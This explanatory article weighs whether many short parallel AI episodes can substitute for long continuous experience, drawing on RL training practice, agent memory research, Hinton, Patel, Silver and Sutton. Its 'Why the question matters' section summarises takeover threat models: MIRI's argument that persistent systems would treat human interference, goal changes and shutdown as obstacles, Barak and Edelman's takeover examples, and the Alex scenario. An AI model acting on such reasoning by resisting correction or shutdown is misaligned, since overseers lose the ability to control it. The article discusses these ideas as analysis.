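# Can many short AI episodes in parallel replace long, continuous experience?

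## What is being compared

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network affects the others, and they hold what the model learned in training. A company with the file can run the model on many computers at once, and each running copy is called an instance. A thousand instances can work for a thousand customers in the same hour. A person can't be copied this way, so they need a year to gain a year's experience.

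Much of what people become good at over months and years seems to require that much time. They see a long project through, earn a colleague's trust, and find out how a decision they made months earlier turned out. An AI company can collect far more hours of experience than one person could live through, but it collects them in short, separate episodes. Whether these can replace long, continuous experience depends partly on how models learn and partly on what counts as replacing it.

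### How a present-day model learns

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international group of experts, describes the first stage, pretraining, as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. A language model practises predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end of pretraining, the model has processed many accounts of long projects but has not carried one out itself.

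Models practise through reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe the usual set-up. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take. It makes an attempt, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that successful strategies become more likely. In one typical task, the model has to fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests to see whether they now pass. In another, the model has to use a replica of the Airbnb website to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. Each attempt is an episode with a start and an end, and the next one begins afresh.

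In this kind of training, the model attempts each task many times. The algorithm learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Running many short attempts in parallel is thus already the usual way to train a model. The same interviewees reported growing demand for longer tasks, though "longer" is relative. The founder who called them the future direction gave the example of a job that runs across several browser tabs and ends with submitting something.

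Chess can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its next action, which in chess is a move. The reward is the number that training tries to increase, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A value function is a learned estimate of future reward from a given situation. Ignoring draws, a value of 0.7 in the middle of a game means the player is expected to win about 70% of games from that position. This estimate lets the algorithm judge a move long before the game ends. A batch is a group of episodes, often from many instances running at once, that the algorithm uses together for one update of the weights. In the simplest setup, every instance in a batch uses the same policy, and none can learn from the others' games while playing its own.

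A model's weights mostly stay the same after release. Praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change them, as the AI publication Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) points out, and what looks like a chatbot's memory of a customer is a separate database of past chats that the system can consult. Developers do retrain models after release, partly on what they learn from users, but they do it in rounds, and an instance in the middle of a job gains nothing from a later round.

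A model with fixed weights can adapt only through its input (*Memento-Skills*, 2026). Part of that input is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. Adapting to what is in the window without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Information that no longer fits in the window can be kept in written notes. An agent (a model with tools and a goal) saves a file, and a later instance reads it.

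Agents with fixed weights can improve from experience on the job by keeping notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave such agents an external memory to store verdicts on their work and corrections to it. With Mistral Large, the success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a baseline that looked things up in an unchanging store, and the agents solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) places the gain outside the model, because every session starts from the same weights. Without the notes, the agent is no more competent than before, and this limit may show on problems that are truly new.

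In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a beginner who tries to play the saxophone, writes down what she learned and leaves. Another beginner reads the notes and tries, and this continues indefinitely. Patel thinks no text they could write would let the next student play well at the first attempt. The analogy is strongest for skills of the hand and ear. Much of what an experienced office worker knows, such as who signs off on what and which supplier always delivers late, can be conveyed fairly well in a memo. Even so, notes have not made up for the lack of continuous experience in practice. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) still describes current agents as unable to improve reliably from experience over long deployments.

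### Total experience and episode length

Suppose a company runs a million instances for one hour each, and every instance starts its own new project. Their episode length is one hour, and their total experience, the summed length of all the episodes, is a million hours. That is about 114 years around the clock, or 500 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

Some events, such as a rare kind of database failure, might have a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in any given hour. Such an event should happen about ten times among the million instances (1,000,000 × 1/100,000), and the chance that it never does is roughly 1 in 22,000. One person working 2,000 hours a year would wait about 50 years for it on average, which is longer than most careers.

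Some situations, however, arise only in the sixth month of a project. For example, a client who agreed to everything at the start might begin to dispute the contract because of how the team handled a delay in month four. At 2,000 hours a year, the sixth month begins after about 830 hours of work. None of the million instances runs that long, and increasing their number to a billion would not change that.

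| Arrangement | Total experience | Rare events to expect | Sixth months reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 instances, 1 hour each | 1,000,000 hours | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 instances, 1,000 hours each | 1,000,000 hours | 10 | 1,000 |
| One person, 50 working years | 100,000 hours | 1 | up to 100 |

The first two rows have the same total time. Only that total matters for the database failure, because its chance of happening in any hour does not depend on earlier hours. The contract dispute develops out of earlier events, so an instance can encounter it only by running long enough for those events to happen.

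A developer could get around this by starting an instance in the middle, with the files of a project already in its sixth month. The instance would then meet the angry client, but it would not have made the decisions that angered him. It would therefore miss serial experience, in which each step follows from earlier ones and the learner carries its past forward.

The same difference appears in a published proposal. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. Forethought estimates that within four months an AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job (the exact figure is 333). Many of the people recorded would be in the sixth month of a task. But because each recording would cover only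 four months, none would contain both a decision and a consequence that arrived five months later, unless the later footage mentioned the earlier decision.

By one measure, total experience has not been scarce for some time. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman estimated that an average worker reads and hears about two million tokens a year. They compared this with the roughly one trillion tokens they expected developers to train future models on. They put the result at 5 million years of a worker's intake, but their own figures give 500,000. Either is far longer than a career. However, this measure leaves out the actions a worker takes and their results.

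### Three meanings of "substitute"

Someone who asks whether short parallel episodes can substitute for long experience may mean any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

In the most demanding sense, replacing long experience means reaching the same final skill. A model trained on short episodes would have to do everything that a person with twenty years in the job can do, including handling unusual cases that the person recognises because a similar one went wrong a decade earlier.

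A lower bar is whether the AI is skilled enough to matter in practice. An AI project manager might be worse than the best human one and still be good enough for a firm to give it the work. Likewise, a system that pursues a harmful aim can do great damage without being the world's best strategist, as long as it is good enough against the people trying to stop it.

The third meaning is reaching the same skill sooner. Parallel copies speed up some lessons enormously and others not at all. A million instances cut the wait for the rare database failure from 50 years to under an hour. But if a decision takes six months to show its effects, a million copies have to wait six months to see them, just as one would. Only a simulation or a good early indicator of the result would shorten that wait.

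### Why the question matters

Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe involve a system that works towards a goal in the real world for months or years while people try to stop it. *The Problem* (2025) makes this premise explicit. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. MIRI argues that plans keep going wrong in the real world, so a system that completes complex work over a long time must be persistent and good at foreseeing obstacles and getting around them. In MIRI's view, these same traits would lead the system to treat human interference, changes to its goals and its own shutdown as further obstacles. If so, an AI that cannot keep a plan going for long is much less of a threat of this kind.

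Barak and Edelman split the premise into two hypotheses, and they think a loss of control to AI requires both. The first is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals, and the second is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Their examples of what a takeover might involve include founding many companies to raise money, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. They grant the first hypothesis for the sake of argument. They doubt the second because they think people would have capable short-term AIs on their side and the world is too chaotic to reward very elaborate plans. They are therefore disputing the second meaning of "substitute", whether an AI's long-range skill would ever be enough to matter against people aided by short-term AIs.

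*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* tells a takeover story in which such skill comes mostly from training in the laboratory. A company trains a model named Alex with no contact with the real world, and only later deploys many copies of it to automate research in science and technology, so Alex must already have much of its competence when it leaves the lab. The essay concedes that the story is very unlikely in this exact form.

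Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, does not believe that many short parallel episodes could replace long, continuous experience. He criticizes stories such as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads within about a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that for most tasks the material for practice does not exist until someone acts in the real world "in serial time". He does not rule out superintelligence, but he expects it to depend on slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy, so he disagrees with the scenario about timing.

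The answer also matters for policy. If Reed is right, the skills AI would need in catastrophe scenarios would develop largely in the open, among customers. He suggests that the growing concern about what AI companies do internally may therefore be misplaced. If he is wrong, those skills could appear in a data centre before anyone outside has seen them used.

Mass deployment is one proposed answer to the critics' question about training, and it need not be as slow as Reed supposes. Patel imagines a model whose developer updates it every day from millions of sessions of real work. Forethought expects AI to invent far more efficient ways of learning first, and guesses that it would then learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year. Millions of sessions a day would provide enough total experience, but they would provide long experience only if the sessions were long, or if the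 developer could combine short ones into something that teaches the same lessons as long experience.

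## The case that many copies add up to long experience

Every copy of a model can acquire what any other copy learns. The argument that parallel experience can replace a long career builds on this advantage over people. Its strongest form has four steps.

1. Instances of the same model can share what they learn exactly, because a change to the weights has the same effect in every copy. People have to explain and demonstrate, and the listener takes in only part of it.
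2. Many instances together meet far more kinds of situation than one person does, including rare events that most people never see in a whole career.
3. One person's long experience is a small sample. Few careers include ten company launches, and someone who has launched three companies cannot easily tell good judgement from luck.
4. A model that pools the experience of all its instances should therefore match a person with a lifetime in the job, and probably do better.

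A single career can prove less than it seems to. Suppose there are two ways to launch a company, one of which succeeds 40% of the time and the other 20%. If a founder manages ten launches, an extraordinary number for one career, and tries each way five times, there is about a 36% chance that the worse way will do at least as well as the better one. With 500 launches of each kind, the chance of that happening is practically zero. The calculation assumes that the launches are comparable and that someone followed each to its result.

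### Hinton on sharing weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued for the first step in several talks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) compares digital computers with analog ones that work more like brains. An analog computer could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, but what it learned would be lost when that hardware failed. A newer machine could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. On digital computers, thousands of identical agents can each study a different dataset and then average the changes to their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

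Suppose three copies start with a certain weight at 0.50. One trains on contracts, one on medical records and one on computer code. The training algorithm calculates changes to that weight of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so all three copies move to 0.52. The algorithm averages the changes to every other weight in the same way.

In the simplest kind of training, this loses nothing. Write L_i(w) for the error that a model with weights w makes on copy i's data. The algorithm changes the weights by −η∇L_i(w), where the gradient ∇L_i(w) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the size of the step. The average over N copies is

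−η · (1/N) · Σ ∇L_i(w) = −η · ∇[(1/N) · Σ L_i(w)]

The right-hand side is the change a single machine would make after training on all N datasets, if they are the same size. The equality holds when the copies each take one step from the same weights, but it isn't guaranteed if they take many steps before averaging.

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. At 17 bits each, enough to pick one token out of about 130,000, that comes to 3.4 billion bits, or roughly a three-hundredth of one exchange. However, the number of bits exchanged doesn't measure how much the copies learn, because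 many of those bits may change nothing that matters.

Hinton concedes that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* also quotes him as saying that neural networks could "learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world". His main claim is about how much models know, but a model can know a great deal about company launches without being able to carry one through.

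Models also learn little from each piece of experience, according to Patel's numbers. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. If a model needs a thousand attempts to learn what a person learns from one, the experience of a million instances is equivalent to that of a thousand people. That is still a lot, but slow learning cancels much of the advantage of having many copies.

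The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to an essay by Patel (2025), expects developers to accept this waste because a model has to learn something only once before they can use the result everywhere. He calls this "learn once deploy many". He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, which equals about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much as a person does from the same experience and computation, a single run of that size would produce something vastly superhuman. Greenblatt therefore thinks that models will either keep learning less than people do from each example or need more computation than a brain to learn as much.

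### Copies that learn at work

In the June 2025 essay that Greenblatt was answering, Patel applies the idea of sharing to work after release. He describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take jobs throughout the economy and learn while doing them, as people do. Because the systems are copies of one model, they can combine what they learn, and a single AI ends up learning every job in the world. He thinks such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even without further advances in algorithms. In most other accounts of an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research inside a laboratory.

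In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) imagines billions of human-like minds on servers that can "copy and merge all their learnings". He expects this within a decade or two. A new instance at a company could read all the internal messages and files in minutes and acquire the skills of the company's other AI workers. Hiring would also be less risky, because the company could start another instance of a model it had already vetted.

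The essay also reports a suggestion that the AI researcher Beren Millidge made to Patel in conversation. Agents would learn from doing jobs, and a central "hive mind" model would absorb what they learned in batches through distillation (training one model to reproduce what another can do). Only the central model would have to hold everything, so the agents could be quite specialised. One might have a general reasoning core plus what it needs for auditing, and another the same core plus what it needs for running a warehouse.

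Neither proposal relies on agents that stop after a few hours. Patel's test of human-level learning on the job is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. Each agent he describes already has long experience, and pooling multiplies it. His essays therefore support the claims about sharing and breadth much more than the claim that short episodes would be enough.

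Patel's later plan uses shorter stretches, but they are still far longer than an hour. His June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes how AIs might learn at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside a user for a full week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer distils what the AI learned that week into the shared weights, and everyone's copy improves. Patel thinks AI companies are currently wasting the experience their models get from working with users. By his estimate, 30 to 50% of their computing power goes into running models for users, and almost none of that work makes the models better.

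### Diminishing returns

Patel expects each additional copy to add less. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, he writes, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

Suppose a million instances each do one hour of consulting, and a certain kind of problem comes up in any given hour with probability p. The chance that only the last instance sees it is p(1 − p)^999,999, which is at most about 1 in 2.7 million, when p is one in a million. For the last instance to add one new kind of problem on average, consulting would need to have at least 2.7 million different kinds. Some fields may have that many, but most jobs probably don't.

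Patel would not be surprised if the gains followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of instances removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. He does not suggest a rate, but if each doubling removed 7% of the remaining errors, a thousandfold increase from 1,000 instances to a million would cut errors by only about half.

A power law would limit how far pooling can take a model past human skill, but it wouldn't stop the model from reaching human skill. If the first few thousand instances cover most of what a job involves, the remaining 990,000 or so add little. The objection is therefore weaker against the claim that pooled experience is good enough for practical use than against the claim of an explosion. Patel also expects competitors to copy any early success at continual learning within months, so he doubts that one company's model would get far ahead of the rest.

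Some knowledge may not be worth pooling. Patel points out that much of what an employee learns concerns one workplace, such as how its systems fit together and how to get things done with the people there. He doesn't think developers can put all of this into a shared training run. Systems that already learn from users all day avoid the problem by learning one narrow thing from everyone. For example, the model that suggests edits in the code editor Cursor learns from more than 400 million requests a day, always by predicting which edits programmers will accept. A single user's session may be enough for a person to learn from, but it is far too little to retrain a model on.

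Millidge has doubts about how close any of this is. In a blog post that Patel quotes, he notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars paying experts to write questions and example answers for the exact skills they want. He takes this as a sign that the models still lack the core ability to learn that a truly general AI would need, and it has moved him slightly towards expecting such an AI later. He also worries that continual learning is in tension with long-term memory, according to Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms. In his account, a memory points to patterns elsewhere in the network rather than storing the information itself. New learning that changes those patterns can presumably leave old memories pointing at the wrong thing. A central model that kept absorbing the work of thousands of agents would be especially exposed to this problem.

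### How Patel's forecast has changed

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a human by 2032. That December, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, or until 2030 to 2035. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more hopeful. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seems.

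Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the June essay that continual learning had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate AI research first and then quickly make the missing discoveries. In December, Patel still found this kind of argument "super implausible", because an AI that couldn't learn as well as a child would have to discover how such learning works.

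He has since adopted much the same argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. If "every field" includes jobs that people learn over months, his forecast implies human-level learning by the early end of his previous range. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that current models still lack basic learning abilities. He noted that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor.

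The new date rests on automated research in the laboratory, where an experiment can often show quickly whether an idea works, so it is not further evidence for pooling. In December, he had called continual learning the main driver of progress once AI reached human level. By November, he expected automated research to bring AI to that level.

### What the short episodes would have to contain

The copies Hinton describes share what they learn from their data, and the agents Patel describes share what they learn over weeks or months of work. Neither argument shows that episodes of a few hours would be enough. That would require the short episodes to contain, in pieces, what long experience teaches.

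Suppose 1,000 new companies each run for nine months. Half of them hire quickly in month two, and half lose their biggest customer in month nine. Thousands of instances each spend an hour inside one company in one of those two months, and the developer pools everything they saw. The pooled model can estimate both shares precisely, but the observations would be the same whether all 500 fast hirers lost their biggest customer or only 250 did, as would happen if hiring had nothing to do with the loss. More one-hour visits of the same kind would not show which is true.

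Short episodes would be enough if the later ones included a record of the earlier ones. If a company's files in month nine show when it hired and why a customer left, a single instance can connect the two within an hour, and thousands of instances can check whether the pattern holds. But a company's files show much less of the history that still matters than a chess position, which shows nearly all of it. The customer may never have told anyone at the company why it left.

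## The case that long experience cannot be replaced

A founder may know why a customer left even if the company's files don't record the reason, because she took the angry phone call and remembers what she promised a year earlier. People who think long experience can't be replaced believe much of what matters is learned this way. They can base their case on any of three reasons: some feedback arrives late, some situations exist only after a long history, and people have to learn some skills in order because each builds on the last.

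### Late results

Someone who moves on after a week doesn't see consequences that take years to appear. If a school changes how it teaches reading to six-year-olds, the head teacher may have to see how well they read at eleven before knowing whether the change was a good one. Relationships have similar delays. A manager who covers for a colleague's mistake may learn only a year later whether this made the colleague more loyal or more careless.

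Delay limits how often a learner can correct itself. If a decision takes six months to show its effects, a learner can decide, see the result and adjust only 20 times in ten years. If the delay is five years, it can do so only twice. A million copies could try a million variants in each round and learn far more from it, but the number of rounds would stay the same. This limit matters most when the right thing to try next depends on the last result.

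However, no copy has to keep running during the wait. One copy can make a decision in January and another can read the result in July, as long as somebody recorded what the first one did and why. Late feedback shows that some learning takes calendar time, but not that it takes long episodes.

### Situations with a history

*Agents in the Large* (2026), which proposes a design for agents that serve people over long periods, distinguishes a long task from a long-lived setting. A task ends when the agent reaches its goal, but the setting continues. Users keep their preferences, and old decisions still affect new work. For example, a two-minute request to arrange a meeting can go badly because two of the guests fell out last spring.

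In the third year of a plan, a planner mostly deals with the results of her own choices from the first two. Old friends tell each other things they would never tell a stranger, so a million first conversations would include few of them. Some consequences also require a past, because a person can lose a reputation for keeping promises only after earning one.

*Experience Rot* (2026) measures how much an AI agent's history can affect its performance. In its experiments, agents attempted final tasks that depended on an earlier task. Agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded 3 to 10% of the time. When the conversation contained earlier tasks whose lessons still held, agents succeeded 97 to 100% of the time. When those lessons were out of date, the success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The rate fell with more experience because agents that had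 used a tool more often relied more on what they remembered about it.

The agents needed information from the past, but they didn't need to have run continuously. Valid experience made the final task possible in every storage format tested, including written notes. Ten earlier tasks are also a much shorter history than a friendship or a career.

### Skills built in order

A project manager first learns how long her own work takes, then how far to trust other people's estimates, and only then how to plan the work of fifty people. Someone who wants to settle disputes between colleagues must first learn to notice when one is annoyed. A doctor has to know what a normal recovery looks like before she can spot one that is slowly going wrong.

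Running many attempts in parallel doesn't remove the need to learn skills in order. Suppose a job has three stages, and an untrained model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing each. Its chance of completing the whole job is then 1 in a billion. If a million instances all attempt the whole job, there is a 99.9% chance that every one fails and the model learns nothing. If they practise only the first stage, about 1,000 succeed. Once the model has mastered that stage, a million attempts at the second produce about 1,000 more successes, and the model can then move on to the third.

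The model in this example has to learn the stages in order, but each episode can be short. Each instance can practise one stage, provided the developer can start it where the previous stage ends. The skill is stored in the weights, so it carries over from one round to the next. If each stage is quick to grade, all three rounds might fit into a day.

### Contact, lasting change and unbroken length

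Short laboratory episodes may lack contact with the real world, lasting change in the learner, or a long stretch of uninterrupted experience. A developer can provide any one of these without the others.

| Arrangement | Contact with the real world | Lasting change in the learner | Unbroken length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support chatbot with fixed weights talks to each customer for ten minutes | Yes | No | No |
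| Cursor updates its edit-suggestion model from many users' choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent with fixed weights runs one real project for six months | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model trains in a simulated company for ten simulated years | No | Yes | Yes |

Arguments that people learn by doing support the first column, and arguments that notes are a poor substitute for learning support the second. Only the third column is about episode length.

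### Silver and Sutton's streams

The best-known case for long experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who played a central role in the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton predict that agents will live in "streams of experience, rather than short snippets of interaction". They complain that little or nothing carries over between a language model's conversations, and that the model aims only at results within the current one.

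They describe a health agent that tracks a user's sleep, exercise and diet through wearable devices for many months and adjusts its advice to the trends. A language tutor would follow one student for months or years. A science agent would pursue a goal such as finding a new material, partly by running simulations and suggesting real experiments. In each case, a step may bring no benefit at first, or even do harm, but help in the long run. An agent that aims only at immediate results would never choose such a step. For example, a tutor might make a student speak from the first lesson, which could lower this week's test score but raise next year's.

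These examples combine late feedback with a long history, so they are relevant to whether experience must be long. But parts of Silver and Sutton's proposal would reduce the need for long experience. Several of the signals they would use as rewards, such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep, arrive daily. They also want to revisit value functions and estimate them from streams that have not yet ended. A health agent could then learn something from January's data before the year is over.

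Silver and Sutton's main sign that the new era has begun also comes from separate problems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them. This is strong evidence that a model can learn from its own experience, but a proof has a clear end, and the program can check it without waiting for results from the real world. They also say that earlier systems trained in simulators did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. They don't compare an agent that learned from one long stream with an agent that had the same amount of experience in short episodes.

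*Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, in The Decoder, reports that Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which he says will build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and wants to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Those systems learned from huge numbers of separate games, so the company will have to adapt them if it wants agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience.

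Silver and Sutton expect long-running agents to be riskier in one respect, because people will have fewer opportunities to intervene. They also think slow feedback from the real world may provide some protection by limiting how quickly AI can improve itself. For example, even a drug that AI helped design still needs real-world trials.

### Learners that keep changing

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (Nichols, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, July 2026). In Sequoia Capital's interview with the two, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton's main complaint about language models in use is that "the weights never change". He finds it strange that anyone expects a system that has stopped learning to have a PhD holder's expertise. Requiring the weights to change is a stricter demand than the one in his essay with Silver, which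 also counted adapting within the context window as learning.

Sutton and Javed base their view on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton applies this to relationships. He had talked with his interviewers about investing that day and cared what they were thinking, which he says no artificial data could have told him.

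Javed illustrates lasting change with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn again by watching their feet. This long experience consists of many short walks, with a night's sleep between days of practice, and the same brain keeps what it learned from each walk. A model's experience could have the same structure if its developer updated the weights after every short session.

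Patel's saxophone example has the same limit. His beginners fail because each one starts with an untrained brain and has only the others' notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he concludes that at some point "you have to accumulate the experience into the brain". But if each student could start with the previous student's brain, the hundredth would already have learned from 99 lessons and could probably play. The example is therefore evidence against using notes to replace changes to the learner, but not against pooled weight updates, which Patel expects developers to get working eventually.

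Notes may also be more useful than this argument implies. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can inspect, edit and reason about a written record of how it does things, which people can't do with their habits.

Javed accepts that Cursor's edit model already learns continually, but he considers pooling data from so many users inefficient. Someone who wants to teach the model one specific thing, he says, shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 other people over what it learns. Most uses provide only a single stream of data, and updating a present-day model on one example at a time damages what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by training on large batches of data from many users.

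Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely change with each new example, and continually adding new units with random weights to try out. *The Oak Architecture*, his outline of a complete system, includes the separate step sizes. Its agent also keeps creating new abstractions in five steps, starting with a new feature and a subtask based on it, so that later knowledge can build on earlier knowledge. This is still a research plan, though he and Javed hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

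Giving each user a separately trained model would also be expensive. By Patel's rough estimate, a large model runs efficiently only when one set of weights produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A person with private weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Large companies could generate enough traffic to justify their own weights, but for individuals a shared model would be cheaper.

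Sutton doesn't object to copying a trained robot, and he expects people to do it and let each copy keep learning. Hinton's copies average their changes and stay identical, while Sutton and Javed expect many minds with the same design but different knowledge, because no single system can learn everything in a big world. This is a stronger reason to doubt that one model could learn every job than to doubt that short sessions could teach a model one job.

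### Reed on practice in the real world

Reed thinks AI lacks problems to practise on, and that these come only from "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time". He thinks AI has improved so quickly at programming because programmers left the work itself on the internet. For most other tasks, there are only descriptions and advice, and he compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. In his view, learning more from each example would not help with these tasks, because there are no examples to learn from.

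He adds that customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so nobody can collect that data before there is something to sell. This is one reason he doubts that simulation could fill the gap, though he calls the point speculative. He similarly argues against expecting AI researchers in a data centre to invent a perfect method of continual learning, because they could not tell which method was best without a varied set of real problems.

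All of this supports contact with the real world, but very little of it suggests that the contact must be long and continuous. Reed's own example is the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and by about the fifth minute of play his idea of how the game will go is worthless. Five minutes against real opponents would have been enough to teach him that. A developer could use millions of short jobs to carry out the wide deployment he calls for.

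The phrase "serial time" best fits a possibility that Reed mentions in a footnote and credits to Herbie Bradley. The tasks that need doing may change each time companies deploy AI, so the next problems to practise on would appear only after the previous deployment. Progress would then come in rounds, as it does with slow feedback. Developers could run any number of short episodes within a round but could not skip to a later one.

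### Where length itself matters

Only the argument from history and Silver and Sutton's case for streams bear on length, and both depend on what is lost when an episode ends. Suppose a different instance teaches the same student each day for a year, and each reads the previous one's notes. If the notes hold everything useful, the student in effect has one tutor. But a tutor may respond to a hesitation that nobody would think to write down. If each handover kept 99% of what mattered and the losses compounded, less than 3% of what the first instance knew would remain after 365 handovers. If each kept 99.9%, about 69% would remain. Full recordings of the lessons could prevent much of this loss, if later instances had time to review them or the developer trained the model on them.

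The developer also has to keep the student's year as one continuous episode, because single days with 365 different students would not show whether a mistake in the first month still held a student back in the tenth.

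## The case that short training can produce agents able to do long work

Supporters of a third position think training doesn't have to contain long experience if it produces a model that learns well during long work. An experienced project manager who moves to a new company knows nothing about its people or its past, but she reads old files, asks who decided what, and within months can run a project there. Supporters think an AI model could do the same.

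Patel describes this as the big research bet AI companies are making, though he has doubts about it. The companies train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of practice environments. They hope this produces a general ability to make progress on an open-ended job for weeks, despite mistakes and ambiguity. A model with fixed weights would still need a way to carry what it learns through a job that lasts months. It could keep the whole job in its context window, write notes for later sessions, or split the job into parts that are each short enough to finish in one session.

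### Keeping the job in the context window

In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Amodei told Patel that he first saw a model learn from its input around 2019. Someone gave it a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by doing a rough version of linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem in training.

Amodei thinks today's models do this on a much larger scale. He says a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. Reading that many words at 250 a minute would take about 67 hours.

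Patel often hears that new employees become useful only after six months, and optimists hope to fit those six months into a model's context window. Barak and Edelman's estimate of two million tokens a year puts six months of reading and listening at one million tokens, which fits in the largest windows now on sale. Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens by adulthood implies between five and six million in six months, more than those windows hold. Neither figure includes what the employee sees, and video fills a window much faster than text.

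Amodei considers longer context windows an engineering problem, because developers mainly have to train on longer inputs and find enough chip memory to run them. Patel objected that users find models get worse as the window fills. Amodei replied that this may happen when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then runs it on long ones. Patel later took this answer as a hint that skill learned on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. If Patel is right, developers will need long training examples. But these could be recordings of past projects, which a model can read far faster than the projects happened.

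Patel also argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them see general patterns, while a model that keeps everything in its context window only accumulates more text. Amodei himself describes learning in context as "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with how people learn on the job.

### Notes between sessions

When the context window fills up, many agents write a summary and continue from that. Dwarkesh Patel has complained that the programming agent Claude Code often undoes an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests writing the reason in a code comment, where the agent will see it whenever it considers a change.

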